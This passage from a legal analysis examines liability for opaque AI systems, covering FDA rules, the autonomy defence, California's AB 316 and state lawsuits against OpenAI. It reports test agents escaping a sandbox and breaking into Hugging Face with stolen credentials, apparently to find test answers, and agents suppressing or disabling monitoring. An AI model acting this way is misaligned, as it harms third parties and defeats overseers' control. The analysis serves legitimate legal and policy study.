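- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software.

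Software that fails the fourth condition is still legal, but it remains a device subject to FDA oversight. The maker of an opaque model can therefore either show clinicians the basis for the model's advice or accept that oversight. This is fairly close to London's position, except that FDA authorisation often involves much less testing than London wanted. The first condition keeps image-reading software under FDA oversight however explainable it is, so the exemption gives no reason to replace an accurate image network with a simpler one.

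The FDA read the exemption narrowly in its final guidance of September 2022. Software that gave a risk score, or a single recommendation where a list was possible, counted as a device. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on an FDA law blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write that the disclosures the guidance seemed to require were "virtually impossible to meet". According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the statute.

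The FDA issued a looser version on January 6, 2026, and replaced it with another on January 29. Makers may now summarise their method at a level of detail that suits the user. The agency also does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a score for future heart trouble, but not a prediction for the next 24 hours. The agency thinks clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice.

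The guidance still calls for a plain-language account of the basis for a recommendation, however complex or proprietary the software. One of its examples is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that reads a patient's records, including the latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up options. The tool fails the fourth condition because clinicians cannot tell what information it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation. Information of that last kind exposed the asthma pattern. But the guidance sets no standard for how faithfully an after-the-fact explanation must reflect the model, and the CFPB set none for lenders in 2022.

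The exemption also assumes that clinicians can check the software's advice, which some clinicians doubt. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the makers to answer for the tools' safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. The Chamber supported judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, both of which a regulator can assess without an explanation of the model.

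## The defence that an AI system acted on its own

When an AI system causes harm that nobody ordered, its maker or user may argue that no person is to blame. Liability usually depends on what a person intended, caused or should have foreseen. The argument is that if nobody understands the system, nobody intended, foresaw or caused what it did, so nobody is liable. California has banned one version of this defence, although few defendants are known to have tried it.

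### How opacity could defeat a claim

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gave the argument its most detailed legal form. Yavar Bathaee, then a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, thought American law would fail to hold companies liable, and he wanted to fix the law rather than excuse them.

Bathaee notes that courts establish what people intended and caused by questioning witnesses and reading their emails, but a trained network provides no such evidence. He defines the "Black Box Problem" as being unable to fully understand how an AI system decides and unable to predict its outputs. He calls a system a weak black box if experts can probe it and roughly rank the inputs that matter, and a strong one if they cannot.

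Bathaee's main example for intent is an invented trading program whose designer tells it to maximise profit and gives it market data and a Twitter account. The program learns to place orders and withdraw them, and to repost news, some of it false, around the time of its trades. A share price crashes, the program makes money, and investors sue for market manipulation. They have to show that the designer meant to mislead the market, but he meant only to make a profit. Bathaee contrasts this with the prosecution of Michael Coscia for "spoofing", which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Coscia's programmer testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy", an instruction that nobody gives to a network that works out its strategy from data.

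Other legal tests concern a person's reasons. If a bank's AI system overvalues the houses behind its securities, the bank can say that it sincerely believed the valuations, and investors may be unable to show that the system ignored floor area. Under the US Constitution, someone who challenges a neutral-looking government policy as racially discriminatory must prove that officials meant to discriminate. A judge who follows an AI system's sentencing advice may not intend to discriminate, even if the system has learned a bias from past sentences.

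Bathaee reasons that if even a system's creator cannot foresee its effects, a reasonable person cannot either. Claimants must also connect the wrongful act to their loss, and opacity can make this harder for people who use AI. Suppose an investment fund buys shares through an opaque system after a company has lied about its research. To win a fraud claim, the fund has to show that it relied on the lie, but it may not know whether the research affected the system's output.

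Bathaee is most convincing about intent. An investor who can prove carelessness but not an intent to manipulate prices may have no claim, because negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses. But the real trading lawsuits he cites involved programs that mostly followed rules written by people. The claimants lost because they could not show what the defendants had intended, which is difficult whether or not a neural network is involved.

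His argument about foreseeability is weaker, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as a textbook passage in one of his footnotes confirms. The trading program's designer could have known that a profit-seeking program with a Twitter account might spread false news about shares it was trading, even if he could not have known which posts it would share.

Strong black boxes are also likely to be rarer than the argument requires. Experts with a working copy of a system can often probe it by changing its inputs, as Pomerleau did with his driving network. Bathaee accepts that a snapshot of a weak black box, saved at the time of its decision, may be enough for an expert to analyse. If a company kept no copy, the evidence is missing because of the company's record-keeping.

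### Bathaee's remedy

Bathaee opposes minimum transparency standards because he thinks they would outlaw some of the most capable systems, put regulators in charge of design and burden small companies. He also opposes a general rule of strict liability, because developers who cannot anticipate a harm cannot take precautions against it or buy the right insurance.

He proposes instead that courts adjust their tests according to how transparent a system is and how closely people supervise it:

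| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| More supervision | The usual tests of intent and causation apply | The court considers whether it was justified to rely on a system without understanding it |
| Less supervision | The tests are looser, and careless design, testing or monitoring can be enough | Liability is broad, and the maker or user bears the risk of the opacity |

For an unsupervised black box, the court would ask whether harm was a foreseeable result of releasing a system that nobody understood and leaving it to run, instead of whether the maker could have foreseen the particular harm. If a law requires reasons for a decision, the party relying on the system would have to justify what it did.

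Bathaee accepts that his rule would amount to strict liability in dangerous uses, such as medical procedures. This is hard to reconcile with his objection to strict liability, in which he overlooks that developers always control whether to release a system and how widely. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability gives people a reason to do less of a dangerous activity even when they cannot make it safer.

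### Employees, dogs and defective products

Long before computers, courts dealt with independent agents by holding employers liable for wrongs that employees commit at work. Bathaee cites the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that a tavern keeper is liable if a servant sells a customer bad wine, because the servant has an implied general command to sell it. The modern American rule also covers deliberate wrongs if the employee acted at least partly for the business.

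This rule does not fit software perfectly. It makes the employer liable for a wrong that the employee committed, but a program has no legal duties and so cannot commit a wrong. A court has to treat the program's output as if a person had produced it, or find that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the program. In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) prefers to treat the output like a human agent's. He argues that a company that would be liable for a false summary by a human writer should be liable for the same summary by an AI system, because otherwise companies will have a reason to replace people with software to avoid liability.

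Animals offer a closer comparison in one respect, because nobody can question a dog about its motives or sue it. Under traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm such animals typically do, however careful the keeper was. The keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable only after learning that the animal is unusually dangerous. In California, however, dog owners are liable for a bite even if the dog had never shown any viciousness. The common-law rule for domestic animals leaves room for something like the autonomy defence. If a gentle horse kicks someone for the first time, its owner may owe nothing without proof of carelessness. But this defence depends on the horse's good record, and a developer would need similar evidence about its system to use it.

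Product liability does not depend on the maker's intentions, so a maker cannot escape liability just by showing that the product did something nobody told it to do. In many American states, however, a claim about a product's design does depend on whether the risk was foreseeable. A defect in an opaque product can also be hard to prove, which is why the European Union has adopted presumptions that help claimants.

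### Electronic persons

In a resolution of February 2017, drafted by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", who would have to make good any damage they caused. In reasoning similar to Bathaee's, the Parliament suggested that the traditional rules would not identify who should pay once a robot could make autonomous decisions. Electronic personhood was a long-term option on a list that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

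Legal personhood does not require consciousness, since companies are legal persons too. The practical difficulty is that an electronic person may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. If the hospital's drug pump were an electronic person with €10,000, and it injured a patient whose losses came to €500,000, the patient would be €490,000 short unless the maker or the hospital also had to pay. If one of them did, suing the pump would add very little. Compulsory insurance could cover the whole sum, but it does not require personhood, since cars are insured without being legal persons.

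In April 2018 more than 150 European experts in AI, law and other fields published an open letter to the European Commission opposing legal personhood for autonomous robots. They rejected the claim that nobody could be held liable for what such robots did, and attributed it to an exaggerated view of robots' abilities, a superficial understanding of unpredictability, and science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of personhood was suitable, because one based on human beings would give robots human rights, and one based on companies would still require people to represent and direct the robot.

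The experts' view of what machines could do is now out of date, because AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the experts' objection to the legal models doesn't depend on that view. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and by October 2020 the Parliament itself was saying that AI systems have no legal personality.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The most often cited attempt at this defence came in a dispute between Jake Moffatt and Air Canada over a discount on two plane tickets. After Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, a chatbot on the airline's website told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied on time, but the airline refused the discount.

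In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission.

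The phrase was Rivers's paraphrase of Air Canada's argument, but Schneier attributes it to the airline, and so does a news report reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators. Air Canada's actual argument was broader and had little to do with AI, since it would also have covered a human employee who gave the wrong advice.

Moffatt had to prove that the airline was careless, and succeeded even though Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The case shows that a claimant can sometimes prove carelessness without any explanation of how the system worked. But it is a weak test of the autonomy defence, because Air Canada offered no evidence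 that the mistake was unforeseeable, an employee argued its case, and the decision does not bind other courts.

### Google's AI overviews

Google had a better-developed defence in a German case about the AI summaries that appear above its search results. A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled on May 28. Two related publishing companies had complained about the summaries for searches that combined the name of their online shop with the German word for a scam, a combination Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summaries answered "yes", described subscription traps and other dubious practices, and linked the publishers to businesses with which they had no connection. None of the pages listed as sources made that link, and the article cited first did not mention the publishers.

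Google argued that a search engine automatically displays other people's information and is therefore liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. It did not argue that its AI had acted on its own. It added that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The disputed text had disappeared after an update through machine learning, so Google saw no danger that it would come back.

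The court rejected all of these arguments. The summaries contained new statements, and Google had introduced the system and alone had influence over its algorithms. Google could have checked the statements against the source pages without knowing how the network produces its text. The court also held that a reader's ability to look something up does not excuse a false statement. On the danger of repetition, it noted that Google itself had not ruled out the algorithms producing the same claims again, so the system's unpredictability was a reason to grant the injunction.

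Automation also weakened Google's freedom of expression argument, because the court gave less weight to opinions that came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's beliefs.

The ruling does not answer Bathaee's question about foresight, because the publishers sought an order to stop the statements. German law grants such orders without proof of fault, which a claim for damages would normally require. Google told reporters it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes rulings from courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that reach similar conclusions under different laws. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

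If someone does sue for damages, Google will have trouble saying that false summaries were unforeseeable. Schneier cites tests from earlier in 2026 that found mistakes in about 10 percent of summaries, and calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong ones every second. That number is too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. But even a small fraction of that number would make false statements routine and expected.

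### California's ban on the defence

California barred this defence by statute without waiting for a defendant to win with it. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that a claimant blames for a harm. Such a defendant cannot answer the claim by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the bill in January 2025, and it passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

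Some of the bill's supporters agreed with much of Bathaee's analysis. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that machine-learning systems can behave in ways their developers do not foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a sponsor of the bill, was more worried about delay, and complained that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability laws as a corner store.

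TechNet, a network of technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce jointly opposed the bill. They said they understood its purpose but feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could still respond. The objection was still reasonable, because it is hard to describe an accident involving an AI system without saying what the system did on its own.

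Legislators addressed this in an amendment of September 2, 2025. The law now states that defendants may present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was at fault. The California State Assembly's analysis of the amended bill, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), still includes a further complaint from TechNet that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, but this complaint does not fairly describe the amended text.

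As amended, AB 316 has a narrow effect. The maker of the hospital's drug pump could not argue to a California jury that the network caused the overdose by choosing the dose on its own. It could still argue that a nurse had typed in the wrong weight, or that extensive trials had shown no sign of overdoses. If the patient could not rebut the evidence from those trials, a negligence claim could fail, as it could have before the law. The Assembly's analysis suggests that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that a system acted unforeseeably, but the amendment expressly allows evidence of foreseeability.

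Courts may find it hard to separate an argument about foreseeability, such as "nobody could have predicted that the network would do this", from the defence that AB 316 forbids. The law also does not address Bathaee's better point, that some laws require proof of a purpose that no person had.

### How often the defence has worked

The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, and the Assembly's analysis says that it "has not been legally tested". According to the analysis, defendants in cases about AI harm had instead argued that the claimant had not proved the elements of negligence or strict liability, or had invoked freedom of speech or Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

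The two analyses are good evidence that defendants had rarely, if ever, won by blaming the AI. They are weaker evidence of how often inscrutability has defeated a claim. A patient who cannot show what was wrong with a drug pump loses for lack of proof, and the court need not mention autonomy. Lawyers also turn away clients whose cases they cannot prove, and companies settle some of the cases that lawyers do take. A search for successful autonomy defences would miss all of these, and neither analysis describes a systematic search.

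In some early lawsuits over trading algorithms, claimants lost at the outset because they could not allege facts showing that anyone intended to manipulate prices, so the defendants did not need to argue that their programs had acted independently. A useful count would include claims that courts dismissed and cases that lawyers declined, and would record how many failed because nobody could explain what the system had done.

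## Unpredictability as evidence against developers

Defendants cite a model's unpredictability to show that they could not have foreseen the harm it did. But claimants have begun to argue that if a company has said publicly that its models may do dangerous things without warning, its statements help to prove that it knew of the danger when it went ahead. Two American states made this argument against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the autumn of 2026.

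### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to run the test in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. According to KQED, the agents exploited an unknown software flaw, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a computer with internet access. They got into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials. OpenAI says the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. Under either account, people could work out afterwards roughly what the agents were trying to do.

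California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It blames OpenAI for testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI is well aware that its models "do not behave predictably". AB 316 already stops defendants in California from blaming an AI system's autonomy, and the state now treats that autonomy as a hazard OpenAI knew about.

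An attack by unpredictable models can still be foreseeable, because legal foreseeability depends on the kind of harm. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and often took destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task. It does not allege that OpenAI could have named Hugging Face as the target. What OpenAI allegedly knew matters more than the word "unpredictable", since a chatbot might be unpredictable only in harmless ways, such as its choice of adjectives.

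Much of the complaint is about what people at OpenAI did. The state alleges that the company deliberately left safeguards off its experimental models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A court can examine this conduct through test plans, logs and emails, without anyone having to explain a network's weights. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

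Some of California's evidence comes too late to show what OpenAI knew in July. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but only the losses OpenAI knew about before the attack could have warned it. The state also relies on two other admissions, which Boone (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These two admissions are better evidence that the danger continues, which matters because the state wants a court to order changes.

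California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people lost. Knowledge of a hazard can be central to a nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a judgment against former makers of lead paint because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous.

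Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deception. According to the complaint, OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while assuring the public that it ran its experiments under strict control. If the state can prove that OpenAI gave those assurances and knew its controls were inadequate, the assurances were misleading. This claim would be much harder to make if OpenAI had only issued warnings.

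OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a technical report and an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The comparison with other labs suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also suggests that the whole industry knew about the problem, which weakens the defense. American courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few other owners supplied them.

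California also accuses OpenAI of ordinary secrecy, alleging that the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI can hand over its incident records regardless of how well anyone can explain its models, and a judge can order it to do so.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleged that they had pursued profit "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", especially to children. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. He also wanted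 to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT.

The motion was based partly on a list of incidents. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) mentions the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare portal. The state also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) notes that these incidents vary in severity and that most of those investigated so far are not known to have done any harm outside the companies.

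Florida's other ground was statements by people in the industry. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) reports that the state quoted Paul Christiano, who had described "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" when he joined OpenAI's board that month. California's complaint uses the same sentence but attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. Florida also cited an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which supported enforced slowdowns if necessary. It argued that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

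The comparison to Odysseus is clever, but it misdescribes what OpenAI had asked for. Odysseus had only himself tied to the mast, whereas OpenAI says it wants rules for the whole industry. A company can sincerely support such rules while opposing a rule that applies only to itself. The request for regulation also doesn't show that OpenAI has broken any existing law, which Florida has to prove to win its case.

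The warnings also support some of Florida's claims better than others. A board member's fear of losing control of future systems is clearly relevant to whether OpenAI should build them. It is weak evidence that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was harming children, which was the main subject of the original lawsuit. Florida needs evidence about that harm, such as complaints from parents or the company's own tests with young users.

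News outlets had reported no hearing or ruling on the motion by early December 2026. OpenAI had already voluntarily paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed the motion. The company resumed training on October 1, so a judge who takes up the motion will have to consider whether the safeguards OpenAI added are enough.

### Whether companies will stop warning

In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and they expect companies' lawyers to push for blander statements. They point out that punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim, can depend on whether a company knew of a danger and sold the product anyway.

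Private claimants are using companies' statements in the same way. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. It quotes OpenAI's admission that its GPT-4o model had given "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers, and a warning from safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI made the admission after releasing the model, so it is better evidence of how the model behaved than of what the company knew at release.

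The worry is that developers who disclose unpredictable behaviour become easier to sue. Suppose two labs discover that their agents sometimes escape from sandboxes. One publishes the finding and the other circulates it in a private memo. If each lab's agents later attack somebody, the first lab's victim can quote the publication when she sues. The second lab's victim will see the memo only if his case survives until discovery, when the parties must hand over documents, and it may not survive that long without the memo. A third lab that never ran the test would have no such memo to hand over. The law does cover what a company *should* have known, but that is harder to prove than what it has publicly admitted knowing.

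VandeHei and Allen also give the companies' likely answer, that they spoke often about the dangers and took pains to protect users. This defense works only if the precautions were real. A lab can offer its published finding as proof of care if it then fixes the sandbox, but it makes its position worse if it publishes and then runs the next test in the same sandbox. California accuses OpenAI of more or less the latter.

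Staying silent can also expose developers to legal risk. Manufacturers have a duty to warn users about dangers they know of, and Florida is suing OpenAI partly for failing to do so. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies would find it much easier to cut back on disclosures that no law requires, such as research papers and frank essays by executives, from which outsiders learn a good deal.

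So far, OpenAI has continued to publish. It released its October report on disabled monitoring, and later its research on supervision, after Florida had used the company's earlier statements against it. California then quoted both the report and the research. This evidence covers only one company over a few months, and outsiders cannot know how many papers it decided not to publish.

A legislature could protect some kinds of candour without abolishing liability. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless before it, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. The rule does not cover warnings given before an accident. Congress has also barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although courts admit its investigators' factual findings. A similar rule for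 AI could protect a lab's published analysis of an incident while leaving its logs and emails available to claimants. Protecting every warning would go too far, because victims would lose some of their best evidence that a company knew of the risk.

### When the missing explanation is the defect

A developer can know about a danger without being careless, just as a careful surgeon knows that some patients will die. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises the possibility that negligence is the wrong framework for AI agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to outsiders. A developer that took every sensible precaution could win its case, leaving the victim without compensation.

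American law has long imposed strict liability on people who carry out activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully they are done. A developer's statement that nobody can make its agents fully predictable would help a claimant who wanted the same rule for AI. But courts generally reserve this rule for uncommon activities that threaten physical harm, and a break-in at a company's servers is a poor fit.

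Claimants can also turn to product liability law. In an article for CLM, an association for insurance claims and litigation professionals, the Miami defence lawyer Frank Ramos gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian. The engineers can reconstruct what the car did from its logs, but they can't say why. Ramos says claimants are beginning to argue that a product has a design defect if its decisions can't be explained, because nobody can properly monitor, audit or correct it. They would point to safer designs, such as an interpretable model, a log of the factors behind each decision, or a human override that takes effect when the system's confidence is low.

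Ramos thinks such a claimant would not have to prove that the particular decision was wrong. That makes the theory sound easier than it is. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury. For the patient who received an overdose from the hospital's pump, that last requirement would depend heavily on which alternative the lawyers chose:

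| Alternative design | When it would have prevented the overdose | The maker's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable model | If it would have chosen a safe dose for this patient | It would have made more mistakes with other patients |
| A log of inputs and doses | If earlier entries would have exposed the fault in time | This was the first overdose of its kind |
| A maximum dose the network cannot exceed | If the maximum was below the harmful dose | Some patients need more than the maximum |

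A log is the easiest of these to add and the hardest to connect to the injury, because it records an overdose without stopping it. Suppose the pump had already overdosed three patients whose weight a nurse had entered in pounds instead of kilograms. With a log, the engineers could have found the pattern and corrected it before the fourth overdose. If this patient was the first, a log would have been useful only in the lawsuit. The maximum dose would have protected all four patients without anyone having to explain the network. In Ramos's own example, the claimant hardly needs the theory, since a car that drives through red lights is unsafe whatever the cause.

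Ramos argues for the defence that a simple model that misses a tumour is not a reasonable alternative to a complex one that finds it. This argument is good for scans, where opaque networks are still the most accurate, but much weaker for products that use tables of patient records, where interpretable models often do about as well. It does not apply to a claimant who asks only for a log or an override, which can be added without changing the model.

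Some courts judge a design by what ordinary consumers expect, so the claimant may not have to propose an alternative design. One claimant, who wrote *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* in Scientific American, alleges that OpenAI's systems are less safe than ordinary consumers would expect. Public warnings can help the company under this test, because people who have often heard that chatbots make things up may expect less of them.

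Ramos names no court that has accepted the theory. His advice to manufacturers conflicts with the prediction that lawyers will want less on paper. He tells them to record why they chose a complex model over a simpler one, log every decision the product makes and review the logs regularly. A manufacturer with two years of records showing safe performance can present them to a jury. The records matter even more if the model keeps learning after the sale and the manufacturer has to show when the model's behaviour changed.

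### Speech that nobody chose

Companies that say they don't understand why their systems produce particular outputs also risk losing a First Amendment defence, because the amendment protects expression and an output that nobody chose may not be anyone's expression. A Munich court gave Google's AI summaries less weight as opinion for a similar reason.

Justice Samuel Alito raised this doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The US Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, and its majority said that a platform engages in expression when it curates a feed by its own standards. Alito agreed with sending the cases back but not with that reasoning. In an opinion that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined, he wrote that algorithms rank posts using factors that the platforms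 "have not revealed and may not even know". He quoted an article saying that even the people who build AI models don't really understand the models' decisions, and asked whether such decisions are as expressive as human ones.

Alito's phrase conflates secrecy with complexity, and only complexity supports his doubt. A newspaper editor who won't explain why she rejected an article has still made an editorial choice. But complexity doesn't settle the matter, because if a platform trains a network to remove videos of violence, the policy is the platform's own, even if nobody can explain why the network removed one video and left another.

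Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence drew a more useful distinction. It contrasted owners who use an algorithm to carry out their own decision to exclude a message with owners who leave a large language model to determine what counts as "hateful". The distinction depends on how much the owners delegated, which a court can find out from their instructions and training policies.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, drew on Barrett's opinion. Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as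 speech. She let the product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations.

The ruling was narrower than many reports suggested. Conway did not decide that chatbot output can never be speech, and she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

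A company that bases its case on users' right to read a chatbot's words can avoid saying whose words they are. Claiming them as its own expression would make it harder to deny responsibility for them, but saying that nobody chose them would weaken its claim to be speaking.

Foreseeability and free speech are both at issue in lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument concerns a customer's intentions and would be much the same if ChatGPT's output were entirely predictable. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Conway's ruling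 may help her, but it does not bind another judge.

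## Opacity as a reason to ease the burden of proof

A person injured by an AI system may lose in court because nobody can show what went wrong inside it, even if somebody was careless. Bathaee was particularly worried that causation would be hard to prove. European lawmakers have mostly responded by changing who has to prove what, in two laws drafted since 2019. The European Commission withdrew one in 2025, and member states must apply the other from December 9, 2026.

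### The experts' case for helping claimants

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose independent members the Commission had appointed, brought the argument into EU policy with its 2019 report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. The group described many modern algorithms as a black box that people can test but hardly understand. If a smoke detector fails to sound because of a bad wire, an investigator can find the wire. If the software is at fault, an expert has to study the code, which is harder still if the system has kept learning since it was sold. Even when experts could find the fault, cost can defeat a claim, because the victim has to pay them before knowing whether the case is strong.

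The experts' best argument was about equal treatment, that replacing a person with a machine should not deprive an injured patient of compensation. A hospital is normally liable when a surgeon it employs makes a careless mistake, but if it instead uses a surgical robot that malfunctions in a way nobody could have foreseen, the patient may get nothing. An unknown cause would be a weaker reason on its own, since many injuries have unknown causes and the law usually leaves those losses with the victim.

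The experts kept the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm, but wanted courts to relax it in some cases. In one of their examples, a delivery robot injures a pedestrian. Suppose a court finds a 35 percent chance that the cause was an update the retailer missed, a 25 percent chance that it was the retailer's employee overloading the robot, and a 40 percent chance that it was interference by a hacker or some teenagers. No single explanation is more likely than not, so the pedestrian would ordinarily lose. But the retailer is responsible for the first two, which total 60 percent, and the experts would consider making it prove that neither was the cause.

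They also wanted makers to build in logs where this was proportionate, as in a self-driving car but not in a talking doll, whose log would record children's conversations. If a log was missing or the company withheld it, the court would presume that it would have proved the victim's point.

### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The European Commission adopted much of this reasoning in its White Paper on AI of February 2020. It warned that opacity, complexity and unpredictability could leave people injured by AI without the evidence to build a case, and said they should be as well protected as people injured by other technologies. The Commission published its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) alongside the White Paper.

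The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) turned the argument into a draft law. It covered fault-based claims under national law and would have helped businesses as well as individuals. The Commission used "black box" loosely in the draft to mean a mixture of complexity, autonomy and opacity, but dealt with secrecy and complexity separately.

To counter secrecy, the proposal allowed a court to order the maker or user of a high-risk AI system to hand over relevant evidence. An injured person could request such an order before suing if the claim was plausible and the company had already refused to provide the evidence. If a defendant ignored an order during the lawsuit, the court would presume that it had broken the duty the evidence was meant to prove.

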